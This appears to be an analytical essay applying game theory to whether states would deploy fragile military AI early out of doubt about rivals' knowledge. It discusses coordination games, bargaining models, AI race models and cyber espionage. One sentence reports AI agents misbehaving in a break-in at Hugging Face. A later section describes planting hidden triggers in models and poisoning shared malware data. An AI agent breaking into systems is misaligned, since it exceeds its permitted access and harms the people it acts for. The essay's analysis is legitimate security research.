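If the replies are turned off, Row's computer sends a single message and the exchange ends. If one message in ten gets lost, Row is 90 per cent confident that Column has received it. If Column will take the risk after receiving the message, Row's expected gain from taking it is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.7. When Column receives the message, she knows that the situation is good and that Row has good reason to take the risk, so she takes it too. They fail to coordinate only if the message gets lost, in which case Row loses 2.

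The players therefore do better with less confirmation. Row treats silence as bad news when replies are automatic, but when there is only one message, he expects silence and learns nothing from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Monderer and Samet found that players who exchange automatic replies could still agree in advance to take the risk in the good situation, and would lose little on average by doing so. But a player whose first message went unanswered would want to abandon the plan.

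This makes the problem look more manageable for A and B. They need one signal that is reliable enough and some agreement about what they will do if it arrives, rather than endless confirmations, which no two governments could exchange. A message that leaves A 90 per cent confident about B's view might be enough if holding back alone would only be a nuisance, but far too little if it could make A lose the war.

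### Lederman's objection

Lederman thinks both problems rest on a false assumption. In experiments with closely related games, people often take the risk after a few messages, and he doesn't think this is foolish. Most of us would find it strange if a general still refused to attack after receiving his fourth message.

He attributes the problem to the assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. A general is rational here if he attacks only when he believes the other will attack. Suppose the northern general attacks. If he is rational, he believes the southern general will attack. If he also believes the southern general is rational, he believes the southern general expects him to attack. Deriving each further level of belief about the attack requires another level of belief about rationality. If the beliefs about rationality stop at some level, no further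 beliefs about the attack are needed, and two rational generals can attack without common knowledge that they will.

Lederman imagines generals who have never met, each of whom takes seriously the possibility that the other is a fanatic who will attack regardless. He then applies the same idea to the electronic mail game, again with one message in ten getting lost. Column thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Row is the sort of person who takes the risk after sending one message, even though the odds are against him. If Column has received one message and sent one reply, taking the risk is now worth 7/19, or about 0.37, to her, so it is rational for her to take it, and she does. Lederman shows how to extend such models so that the players are rational and believe each other to be rational to any finite depth, but still coordinate.

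The experiments give Lederman some support. Models in which people reason only a few steps ahead predict the results better than models with common knowledge of rationality, although he calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. The philosopher Richmond Thomason objects to Lederman's use of an everyday notion of rationality and would rather study how people actually deliberate and come to share attitudes.

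In later work Lederman goes further and argues that people never have common knowledge of anything, though he doesn't think they need it to coordinate. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice and Bob look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Both can see that it is taller than 100 cm. But eyesight is imprecise, so as far as Alice knows, the mast may look 299 cm tall to Bob. If it does, then as far as Bob knows, it may look 298 cm tall to Alice. After 200 such steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. Immerman replies that the chain breaks if Alice and Bob know that certain heights are impossible, for example because someone has stolen all the masts between 100 and 300 cm.

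If he is right, A and B can coordinate without common knowledge of F, but his solution helps them less than it helps the generals. The fanatic makes coordination easier because he is certain to do what both generals want. The unreasonable rival A has in mind would deploy regardless, and the possibility of such a rival makes it harder for A to hold back. For the solution to help in the same way, A would need to think that B might hold back whatever A did, and few governments think that about their rivals.

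### War over what the enemy knows

In the games so far, both players want the same outcome. In *What the Enemy Knows*, Chadefaux (2018) examines states that disagree over how to divide something, and argues that doubt about what the enemy knows can lead them into war even if both know the facts.

Suppose A and B are negotiating over a territory worth 1. A has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war for it if A is weak and an 80 per cent chance if A is strong. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A demands a share, and B either accepts it or fights. A is in fact weak, so war is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.3 and 0.5 would leave both at least as well off as war.

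If A knew that B knew A was weak, A would demand 0.5 and B would accept. But A thinks B may not know. An uninformed B that thinks A is probably strong will accept even a demand for 0.7, because fighting a strong A would go badly. A can therefore demand 0.5 and be sure of getting it, or bluff and demand 0.7. If A puts the chance that B knows at one in four, its expected payoff from bluffing is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, where 0.3 is its payoff from fighting. This is more than 0.5, so A bluffs. B does know that A is weak, so it rejects the demand and fights.

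Both sides knew that A was weak, and the only thing A didn't know was that B knew. The failure therefore occurred at the second level of knowledge and didn't depend on an endless chain of beliefs. In this example, A bluffs whenever it thinks the chance that B knows is less than half. In general, A bluffs when it thinks that chance is below 1 − 2c/(s−w), where c is the damage war does to each side, and s and w are the chances that a strong and a weak A would win. A therefore has more reason to bluff if war is less damaging or if strength makes a large difference to the outcome.

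In an online supplement to the article, Chadefaux shows that longer negotiations may not solve the problem, even though A could back down after B rejected its first demand. Suppose there are two rounds, and B may be gullible (fairly sure that A is strong), undecided or sceptical (fairly sure that A is weak). A can make one high demand that a gullible B would accept, then another that an undecided B would accept. A sceptical B will reject both and fight, but the risk is worth taking if A thinks that B is unlikely to be sceptical.

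With unlimited rounds, A could in principle keep lowering its demands until every kind of B had accepted, but B won't wait indefinitely when it could fight now. In Chadefaux's example, a weak A again wins 40 per cent of the time, war again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and each round of delay reduces the value of a settlement by a tenth. Fighting at once is worth 0.5 to B, and the best possible offer is worth 0.7. That offer falls to about 0.51 after three rounds and 0.46 after four, so B will wait no more than three. If there are four or more kinds of B, three rounds may be too few to prevent war.

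Letting B speak first does not help either. If a message such as "we know you are weak" persuaded A to lower its demand, an uninformed B would want to send it too, so A would learn nothing from it and the risk of war would stay the same. This applies only to messages that carry no penalty for B and include no proof. B could show A the evidence, though that might reveal how B obtained it.

Chadefaux cites several works on the war in Iraq, including an article by Duelfer and Dyson on "chronic misperception" between Iraq and the United States. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, claiming that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion. Saddam Hussein's government had denied having such weapons, but it had also obstructed inspectors for years and left its enemies unsure whether it had them, partly out of fear of Iran.

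The Iraq case partly fits the model. Iraq was weak, and Saddam knew it. If he thought Washington might be unsure how difficult an invasion would be, defiance was a gamble that could work against a hesitant opponent but would fail against a confident one. Washington was confident, but it was also wrong about the weapons, so the two sides did not agree on the facts as the model requires. The case fits only if the relevant fact is Iraq's inability to stop an invasion, which both governments probably understood. It is also unclear whether the American government would have accepted any offer that left Saddam in power. Iraq is therefore weak evidence that doubt about an enemy's knowledge causes wars by itself.

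In Chadefaux's model, A bluffs to get a larger share, whereas the A with the fragile warning system wants only to be safe. The model makes it plausible that second-order doubt can be dangerous, but we would need a separate argument to show that such doubt would lead states that want only safety to deploy early.

### Whose knowledge counts

"B knows F" is shorthand, because a state is many people who know different things. The engineers in B's laboratory know how their system fails. The officials who buy it have read a summary of the tests, and the commanders who will use it may have seen only demonstrations. The head of government may have had only a ten-minute briefing.

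Messages can get lost inside a government too. Suppose the engineers' warning has to pass from the laboratory to the buyers, then to the commanders, then to the leader, and each step has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. The leader then hears the warning only about 73 per cent of the time. In practice the losses are unlikely to be random, since people who have staked their careers on a project have reasons to soften bad news about it. Even a warning that arrives may not change decisions. OpenAI had investigated its agents' misbehaviour before the Hugging Face break-in, but it still approved new runs.

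Whose knowledge matters also depends on the decision. A minister or head of government may decide whether to deploy a warning system, while a duty officer may have a few minutes to decide whether to believe its alarm. State A could correctly conclude that State B's minister distrusts the system and still be in danger from a State B officer who has never heard that it can fail.

Outsiders can learn about B's engineers more easily than about its leaders. The engineers may publish papers and attend international conferences, but the leaders don't publish their private doubts about the defence programme. According to the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, outsiders can estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres from satellite images and open sources, but have much more trouble finding out which algorithms run there or what they can do. The post suggests that spies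 in the rival's leading AI project would give a government a decent idea of its capabilities and plans. But such spies would mostly report what the engineers think, and A needs to know whether B's leaders have listened to them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michael Chwe in which whether people revolt depends on who talks to whom. Four people each want to join a revolt, but only if at least three take part. If they stand in a square and each talks only to their two neighbours, everyone knows of three willing people, counting themselves. But nobody knows whether their neighbours also know of three willing people, so nobody revolts. If three of the four talk to one another, those three have common knowledge of their willingness, and they revolt without any public announcement.

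Engineers from A and B who meet every year could form a small group of this kind. F might be common knowledge among them while each government remained unsure whether the other knew it. To change that, each side's engineers would have to convince their own leaders that the other side's leaders understand the problem. If B then appoints a new defence minister, A may have to start again, because the new minister may never have read the test reports that made the previous one cautious.

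## The argument for early deployment, premise by premise

The argument that doubt about a rival's knowledge can lead even states that want only safety to deploy early has five premises:

1. The systems are fragile.
2. Each state recognises this.
3. Each state doubts that the other recognises it.
4. A state that misses the fragility will deploy.
5. Being left behind by a rival that deploys is worse than deploying a fragile system.

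The conclusion is that each state deploys early, although both know better.

No published work seems to make this argument in full, so it is reconstructed here from separate sources. Jervis described the hunter who may not understand his situation. Economists who study conflict modelled mistrust mathematically, and writers on AI races argued that fear of a rival makes states careless about safety. Perhaps the closest published argument is in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which discusses a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. It concludes that states would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they believe others will. But it assumes that every state understands what superintelligence would mean for its security. A state that missed this would have no reason to race. Misunderstanding has the opposite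 effect in the argument here, because a state that doesn't know its warning system is fragile has no reason to delay deploying it.

### A game with invented numbers

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how large the harms are. Let k be the harm a state should expect from its own system's fragility, through false alarms, missed attacks and other failures. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image.

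| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0 | −10 |
| **A deploys** | 2 − k | −k |

The 2 is the advantage of being the only state with a system, and the −10 is the damage from being left behind. Nobody has measured these quantities. The numbers only illustrate how the parts of the argument relate to each other.

Suppose k is 4. If A is sure that B will wait, A waits too, because 0 is better than −2. If A is sure that B will deploy, A also deploys, because −4 is better than −10. This is the Stag Hunt again, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does and both prefer mutual restraint. Other values of k give different games:

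| Cost of fragility | What each state does |
|---|---|
| **Below 2** | Deploys, whatever it expects of the other. |
| **2 to 6** | Waits if it is sure the other will wait, but deploys if it thinks the other equally likely to do either. |
| **6 to 10** | Deploys if it is sure the other will deploy, but waits if it thinks the other equally likely to do either. |
| **Above 10** | Waits, whatever it expects of the other. |

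Game theorists call an outcome risk-dominant if players choose it when each thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. At even odds, waiting is worth −5 to A and deploying is worth 1 − k. Deploying is therefore risk-dominant when k is between 2 and 6, and waiting is risk-dominant when k is between 6 and 10.

A state's belief about what its rival knows can change its decision only if k is between 2 and 10. Below 2, both states deploy even if they understand each other perfectly, and above 10, neither deploys even if it thinks the other is unaware of the fragility. So the first premise must mean that the systems are moderately fragile. A 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh shows a similar pattern for two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms race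 forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high.

An improvement in safety can therefore do harm. At k = 7, if two states each think the other is equally likely to wait or deploy, both wait and get 0. If engineers then reduce k to 5, both deploy and get −5. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, includes a related effect called risk compensation. States may respond to a safer technology by using riskier versions of it, which may reduce the benefit of the improvement or even turn it into a loss.

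The game also makes the fourth premise more precise. A government that has missed the fragility thinks k is close to 0, so it deploys. A government that accepts all the research on fragile AI also deploys if it thinks the failures will do little damage, for example if it puts k at 1. For the argument to work, recognizing the fragility has to mean believing that k is above 2. Rendall and colleagues expect even people who try to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe, so B's leaders could be well informed and conscientious and still deploy.

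### How sure A has to be

Suppose that B waits if it is aware of the fragility and deploys if it isn't, and that A puts the chance that B is aware at p. Waiting is then worth −10 × (1 − p) to A. Deploying costs A k for certain and gains it 2 if B waits, so it is worth 2p − k. Waiting is at least as good if

p ≥ (10 − k) ÷ 8.

At k = 3, A must be at least 87.5 per cent sure that B is aware. At k = 4 the threshold is 75 per cent, and at k = 8 it is 25 per cent.

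*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) gives a general version of this calculation. Each player in its model is either normal or "bad", and a bad player always acts aggressively. Two normal players can keep the peace only if each thinks the other is unlikely enough to be bad. If we use the payoffs of the warning-system game and treat an unaware state as the bad player, the highest tolerable chance of facing a bad player is (k − 2) ÷ 8. That is 25 per cent at k = 4, which matches the threshold above. A bad player in the paper's model may want conquest, whereas an unaware B may be as peaceful as A, but the calculation is the same because A cares only about what B will do.

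This exposes a gap in the argument, since the third premise requires only that each state has some doubt. At k = 4, a 10 per cent chance that B is unaware isn't enough to make A deploy if A is confident that an aware B would wait. So the five premises can all be true while both states wait.

Even if A is fairly sure that B is aware of the danger, A may still deploy, because an aware B might deploy if it isn't sure about A. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B is aware, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an aware B trusts A's awareness enough to wait. The chance that B waits is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the 0.75 that A needs in order to wait. Waiting is worth −2.8 to A and deploying is worth −2.56, so A deploys. If B reasons the same way, both states end up with −4, although each was 90 per cent sure that the other understood the danger.

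Doubts add up here as they did for the engineers' warning inside a government, and three doubts of 10 per cent each would leave A only about 73 per cent sure that B will wait. Unlike in the electronic mail game, two levels of doubt are enough, and a defence ministry could well ask both whether B knows and whether B trusts A to know. But A cannot derive the second number, 0.8, from the game. If that number is 0.85 instead, the product is 0.765 and A waits.

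Real governments that are unaware of the fragility may also be slower to deploy than the fourth premise assumes. An unaware B might run out of money, lose a vote in its parliament or fail to build the system. Suppose A thinks B is only 60 per cent likely to be aware, but that an unaware B would deploy only half the time. If an aware B would wait, the chance that B holds back is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is high enough for A to wait. The fourth premise is more plausible for a rival that has already built its system and scheduled its deployment.

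Even where the argument works, races in which both states are aware that their systems are fragile may be uncommon. Suppose each state has a 70 per cent chance of being aware, independently of the other, and both governments know these odds. At k = 4, every state deploys. Both states are aware in 49 per cent of pairs, so about half of these races are needless in the sense that two informed governments could have held back. At k = 8, states deploy only if they think the other state is less than 25 per cent likely to be aware. If they are right, both are aware in at most about 6 per cent of pairs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report a similar result by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who found that, in his model, conflicts between two states that only want security are probably a small share of all conflicts. They add that this need not hold when the states face each other repeatedly.

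### Temptation and fear

So far A's doubts have come from the chance of meeting an unaware rival. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) shows that restraint can also break down between two sides that are both very well informed. In its model, two armed groups repeatedly decide whether to stay peaceful or launch a surprise attack. Let V be the value of lasting peace. A group gets F if it attacks a peaceful rival, S if the rival attacks while it is peaceful, and W if both attack at once. Of these last three payoffs, F is the largest and S the smallest.

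A group can have two motives to attack. The predatory incentive, F − V, is what it gains by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive incentive, W − S, is the loss it avoids by also attacking when its rival attacks.

If the payoffs are common knowledge, peace is possible whenever the predatory incentive is zero or less. The preemptive incentive doesn't matter, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects an attack. The model then adds strategic risk, the danger that a rival acts differently from what one expects because it judges the situation differently. Each group makes its own estimate of what peace is worth. The estimates are very accurate but not identical, and neither group sees the other's. Between equally matched groups, peace now survives only if

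(F − V) + (W − S) < 0.

This holds no matter how small the errors become. A group has to dislike attacking a peaceful rival more than it fears being caught unprepared by an aggressive one.

For A and B, deployment takes the place of attack. The value of mutual waiting is 0, so V = 0, F = 2 − k, W = −k and S = −10. The predatory incentive is 2 − k and the preemptive incentive is 10 − k. Their sum, 12 − 2k, is negative only if k is above 6. The table of ranges has the same boundary because the formula is a test of risk dominance. At k = 4, A would lose 2 by deploying if B waits but save 6 by deploying if B deploys, so the incentive to preempt outweighs the incentive to wait.

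Tiny errors in estimating k can lead governments to deploy even when their estimates are well above 2. Suppose each government's estimate can be wrong by at most 0.1. A government whose estimate is well below 2 deploys whatever it expects its rival to do. One whose estimate is 2.05 would wait only if it were more than 99 per cent sure that its rival would wait, and it can't be, because the rival's estimate may be below 2. So it deploys too. A government with an estimate of 2.2 then has to allow for a rival at 2.05 that will deploy, and the same reasoning applies to higher and higher estimates. It stops at about 6. A government there thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, and a 50 per cent chance that the rival will wait is enough to make it wait.

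Two such estimates can differ by at most 0.2, so the worry needs more than ten steps to spread from 2 to 4. Lederman's objection to the electronic mail game therefore applies here too, since two governments that reason only a few steps ahead might wait if both estimate k at 4. The result is better evidence that mutual restraint at k = 4 is easy to upset than that it must fail.

The model has a more general version for groups that differ in strength, in which each side's reluctance to attack counts. Peace survives if the product of the two groups' V − F, each of which must be positive, is greater than the product of their W − S. If A's cost of fragility is a and B's is b, both between 2 and 10, the condition is

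(a − 2)(b − 2) > (10 − a)(10 − b),

which simplifies to a + b > 12. If A's cost is 4, restraint survives only if B's is above 8. A's decision therefore depends on the quality of B's system as well as its own. A rival with a terrible system has little reason to deploy it, and this reassures A, provided that the rival knows the system is terrible.

### Arms that deter only under common knowledge

The usual case for deterrence is that more destructive weapons make war less attractive. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that this is always true in their model if payoffs are common knowledge and both sides arm equally, because more weapons reduce the payoff from a surprise attack. Under strategic risk it can be false, because more weapons also make it worse to suffer a surprise attack, which can give each side more reason to attack first.

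For example, suppose that lasting peace is worth 6, a surprise attack 4, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −1. The predatory incentive is −2 and the preemptive incentive is 1, so their sum is −1 and peace survives. Both sides then buy weapons that reduce the three conflict payoffs to 3, −1 and −6. This makes attacking a peaceful rival less tempting, lowering the predatory incentive to −3, but it raises the preemptive incentive to 5. The sum is now 2, so peace collapses even though war has become worse for everyone.

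If weapons are destructive enough, the side that strikes first ends up hardly better off than its victim, so it has little reason to hurry. Less destructive weapons may hurt the victim much more than the attacker, so striking first is more tempting. Chassang and Padro i Miquel think this difference may explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting each other, while semi-automatic weapons seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The explanation fits both cases, but they don't test it against data, and civil wars differ from the Cold War in many other ways.

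More powerful AI could have the same effect on A and B as the less destructive weapons. Suppose the loss from being left behind rose from 10 to 20 while k stayed at 4. Both states would still prefer mutual waiting to any other outcome, and with common knowledge they could still achieve it. But the preemptive incentive would rise from 6 to 16, and A would have to be 89 per cent sure, rather than 75 per cent, that B would wait. Better protection for states that hold back would have the opposite effect. If the loss from being left behind were only 5, A would have to be only 33 per cent sure.

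### What a state learns about its rival's progress

Even if doubt is the problem, more information about the rival may not solve it, since models of technology races give mixed results. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. Enmity measures how much a team dislikes a rival's success, from 0 (it doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

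With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the risk of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities, since a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety.

If enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, the corresponding figures are 50 per cent with no information, 78 with private information and 67 with public information, so public information is now safer than private. (The formula that Armstrong and colleagues print for private information would give 94 per cent instead of 78, but it doesn't follow from their own equation for safety.) Ignorance is safest in both cases, but few governments could choose it, since A can hardly build a warning system without learning something about how good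 its engineers are.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. It adds a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When luck plays a large part, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety, and public information about capabilities is safer than private information. Public information becomes more dangerous only when races are highly decisive. States tend to give up safety to get ahead when they discover that their capabilities are close, and tend to relax if they discover a large gap.

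Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the United States believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Khrushchev boasted about Soviet production, and quickly built more of its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 such missiles to its 40. Better information might have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957, which showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in a close contest, seems to have sped up the American satellite programme. These cases were chosen to illustrate a finished model, so they show that its mechanisms are plausible but don't test how common they are.

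A close race may also be safer than a lopsided one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind but fairly capable, and bitterly hostile to the leader, may gamble on an unsafe technology because it has no other way to win. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. A laggard that is weak or less hostile uses the risky technology only if it catches up. So even if A knew that B was behind, A wouldn't know whether it could relax.

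All these models are about how good a rival's technology is. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, everyone knows that the technology is dangerous and that the others know it too. Here A doubts B's judgement, and information about that could have a different effect. Suppose A obtains a report in which B's leaders describe their own system as hopeless. A learns that B is aware of its system's flaws and is far behind, and both facts are likely to calm A. If B's leaders instead describe the system as excellent apart from a few flaws they want to fix first, A learns that B is aware but close. B's awareness favours waiting, but its closeness may make A hurry.

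### How bad it is to be left behind

The argument depends most on the fifth premise. If the loss from being left behind is L instead of 10, A waits when its confidence that B will wait is at least (L − k) ÷ (L − 2), provided that L is above 2. If L is 3 and k is 4, the required confidence is below zero, so A waits whatever it thinks B will do, because deploying would mean losing 4 to avoid a loss of 3.

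L might be that small because A can exploit a rival's fragile system. If B relies on software that mistakes decoys for tanks, A can buy decoys. B's forces might then be weaker with the system than without it, and A would have no reason to deploy a similar one.

How much A gains this way depends on what the system does. An attacker could benefit from blinding B's warning system, but A wants only safety, and tricking the system into a false alarm could lead B to launch missiles at A. A has more to gain from deceiving battlefield systems such as target-recognition software, where B would mostly waste ammunition.

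But it is also unclear why A should lose much by lacking a warning system when B has one. A has good reason to fear that B's system will raise a false alarm and start a war. That danger is the same whether or not A deploys, so it gives A no reason to deploy. In the table, it would lower both of A's payoffs by the same amount in the column where B deploys, and A's choice wouldn't change. Only harm that A could avoid by having its own system counts towards L. This harm may be small unless B's system also lets B's forces find targets or react faster than A's. The fifth premise is therefore more convincing for AI that speeds up fighting than for the warning systems first described.

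Some evidence suggests that people do act on the fear of falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain how competition affected their decisions. This supports the psychology behind the fifth premise, but the participants weren't ministers and no one's security was at stake. Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of an advanced AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

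Armed forces also have reasons to prefer equipment that works. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether wars that aren't between great powers could push states and armed groups into deploying AI they can't fully control. They call this "plausible but highly conditional". It depends on how much performance a state must give up for safety, and on whether it values speed more than reliability and predictability. They are writing about different wars and more advanced AI, but A faces the same trade-off. An army that has already suffered from unreliable equipment may put k very high.

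### When fear makes states aggressive and when it restrains them

The argument assumes that A becomes more eager to deploy if it expects B to deploy. Economists call such actions strategic complements. If the expectation makes A less eager, as in the game of chicken, the actions are strategic substitutes. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) studies when each pattern arises. In its model, two states share a disputed territory, and each can order its troops to occupy more of it. If both do, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede or fight.

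Baliga and Sjöström find that two states' actions are strategic complements when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Each state then moves because it fears that the other will. Otherwise the actions are strategic substitutes, and a state moves because it expects the other to back down. They suggest that the Cold War followed this second pattern. After 1945 the Soviet Union occupied Eastern Europe and the West conceded it, while American troops in Western Europe made clear that an attack there would mean war.

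Their conditions don't transfer directly to A and B, because B can put a system into service without asking A to concede anything. Baliga and Sjöström note that if states feared surprise attacks that led straight to war, high costs could go together with strategic complements. But the distinction is still useful. In the warning-system game, deploying instead of waiting changes A's payoff by 2 − k if B waits and by L − k if B deploys. B's deployment therefore increases A's incentive to deploy only if L is above 2.

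Suppose L is 1 and k is 1.5. A gains 0.5 by deploying alone, but if B deploys, A prefers to wait, because waiting yields −1 and deploying yields −1.5. A now deploys only if it thinks B is fairly likely to hold back. The more A suspects that B has missed the fragility and will deploy regardless, the more reason A has to wait, which is the reverse of the original argument.

### A rival that knows where to look

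Another objection starts from the second premise. If B recognises that systems like A's are fragile, B can look for ways to exploit that fragility. A's system is then more dangerous to A than it would be if B were unaware, but the game leaves this out because it holds k fixed.

Let x be the extra harm A expects if it deploys against an aware B. In the earlier example, A was 90 per cent sure that B was aware and 72 per cent sure that B would wait. Deploying is now worth −2.56 − 0.9x and waiting is still worth −2.8, so A waits if x is more than about 0.27, which is small next to a k of 4. The example favoured deployment only narrowly, so a modest fear of decoys or hacking is enough to reverse the result.

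The objection is strongest when A is almost sure that B knows AI systems are fragile. If A thinks B probably doesn't know, it has less reason to fear exploitation and more reason to fear that B will deploy, and both favour early deployment. To exploit A's system, B must also find a specific flaw, which is hard without a copy of A's software, so A may estimate that x is close to zero if it trusts its own secrecy.

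### Whether conduct gives a rival away

A might be able to learn what B knows from what B does. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) uses this idea to argue against a popular explanation of war, that two states fight because each has private reasons to expect victory. In its example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, the lower loses, and each pays a small fee. Suppose Alice rolls a 4 and is inclined to play. Bob is unlikely to agree with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, she can at best tie, and she would still pay the fee. She should therefore refuse with a 4, and so should he. But if both play only with a 5 or 6, a 5 can't win either, so they should refuse with a 5 too. Two 6s would tie and still cost each player the fee, so nobody plays.

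Fey and Ramsay prove a general version. If two governments start from the same assumptions and war requires both to choose it in full view of each other, they can't go to war merely because both are optimistic. Each should infer from the other's willingness to fight that its own chances are worse than it thought. The result holds even if leaders ignore bad news. Could A and B reason their way out of early deployment in the same way?

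They probably can't, because the model's conditions don't hold here. War in the model requires both sides to be willing, but B can deploy alone. The model also assumes that surprise gives no advantage, whereas A is hurrying only because it fears being caught without a system. In the model, a rival's willingness to fight can only mean that it has good news about its own chances, but B's deployment has at least two possible explanations. B may have missed the fragility, or it may know about it and deploy out of fear of A.

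In the earlier example, A thought there was a 10 per cent chance that B was unaware and an 18 per cent chance that it was aware but would deploy out of fear. If A then sees B deploy, it should still think B is about 64 per cent likely to be aware (0.18 ÷ 0.28). A has learned a little about B, but too late to use it, because once B has deployed, A does better by deploying too, whether or not B is aware.

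Restraint is more informative, since an unaware B never waits in the game. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a version in which one player moves first and the other responds to what it sees. Suppose A moves first, B can see whether A has deployed, and an aware B copies A. At k = 4, A then needs to be only 60 per cent sure that B is aware in order to wait, compared with 75 per cent when they move at the same time. The threshold is lower because B would follow if A deployed, so A could not be the only one with a system.

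The advantage disappears if B often mistakes restraint for deployment. If B misreads A's waiting one time in ten, A has to be 67 per cent sure that B is aware. If B misreads it one time in five, the figure returns to 75 per cent. Such mistakes are plausible with software, because a warning system being tested in a bunker looks much like one in service.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also let the players meet repeatedly. If each can see how the other interpreted its last move, two reasonable players eventually learn to trust each other. If they can't, early misreadings may trap them in hostility permanently, even when misreadings are rare. A may believe it has held back while B believes A has deployed, and when B responds, A mistakes the response for unprovoked aggression. A can also misread B's restraint, since B may be waiting only because its contractor is behind schedule.

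## Secret flaws and advantages that expire

In the deployment game, the harm from fragility was mostly fixed. The harm from a specific flaw depends on who has found it. Suppose A's warning system overlooks any missile that follows one unusual path. While B doesn't know this, the flaw barely harms A. If B finds out, B can attack without setting off the alarm, and A may not realise that B knows until the missiles land. But B's advantage may not last long, because A could retrain the system next month.

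### Why each side breaks in early

Hoffman examines how flaws in machine learning systems that detect and expel hackers might affect relations between states. He presents his argument as a possible worst case. It assumes that these defences will one day work well enough for leading states to depend on them, and that current research on their flaws will still apply.

An attacker needs inside knowledge of a well-protected model. Repeatedly probing the system once it is in service may alert its owner, so the best time to get that knowledge is while engineers are still building the model. At that stage a spy could steal the training data or the model itself, or plant a hidden trigger. A state that wants to be able to attack in five years may therefore have to break in now.

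The defender has a similar problem, because training a model against one deception can open it to another. It has to choose which attacks to prepare for, and the best guide is the enemy's plans, which are in the enemy's networks. A defender who finds the enemy's malicious program there can also update all its other defences to recognise it, which is much quicker than retraining each model. U.S. Cyber Command already publishes details of foreign malware so that private companies can protect themselves in this way.

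Each state may thus break into the other's networks for its own protection, but the victim can't easily tell this from preparation for war, which creates a security dilemma. If A finds that B has broken into the computers where A trains its warning system, B may have been copying the model to improve its own defences, or it may have found the one flaw it needs for an attack. B would offer the same innocent explanation in both cases. A then has more reason to break into B's networks to learn what B found, and B will have the same trouble telling why.

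A state may also harm a rival without breaking the rival's systems. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky was accused of uploading fake malware samples to VirusTotal, a service that security companies share, so that competitors' products would flag harmless files. Hoffman uses the allegation to show how an attacker might destroy a defender's trust in a system that still works. B could similarly provoke false alarms until A's officers stopped believing real ones.

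Hoffman acknowledges that states have so far rarely answered real cyber operations with force. He builds on *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), in which Jason Healey and Robert Jervis ask under what conditions cyber capabilities lead to escalation, rather than whether they do so in general. In his summary, they hold that cyber competition has steadily intensified over three decades and that whatever has kept it within bounds may not last. That is a reason to be cautious about assuming restraint will continue, but it isn't evidence that machine learning will end it.

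He suggests that the incentives to spy and sabotage might be as strong in other strategic uses of AI, though military warning systems aren't his subject. Those incentives could be even stronger for A's system, since B can learn so little about it from outside.

### What changes in a crisis

Hoffman expects machine learning to make crises more dangerous in three ways, one of which is by pushing states to act in haste. Designing an attack without inside knowledge takes time, and so does retraining a defence. A state that lacks information about its rival when a crisis begins will therefore be tempted to break into the rival's systems immediately, when the rival is most likely to take an intrusion for the start of an attack.

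Discovering an intrusion also becomes more alarming. A might find during a crisis that B broke in eight months earlier. It would have no quick way to learn whether B had found a serious flaw, or to check the system for unknown flaws. If A's leaders believe that AI systems are generally fragile, they have less reason to rule out the worst case.

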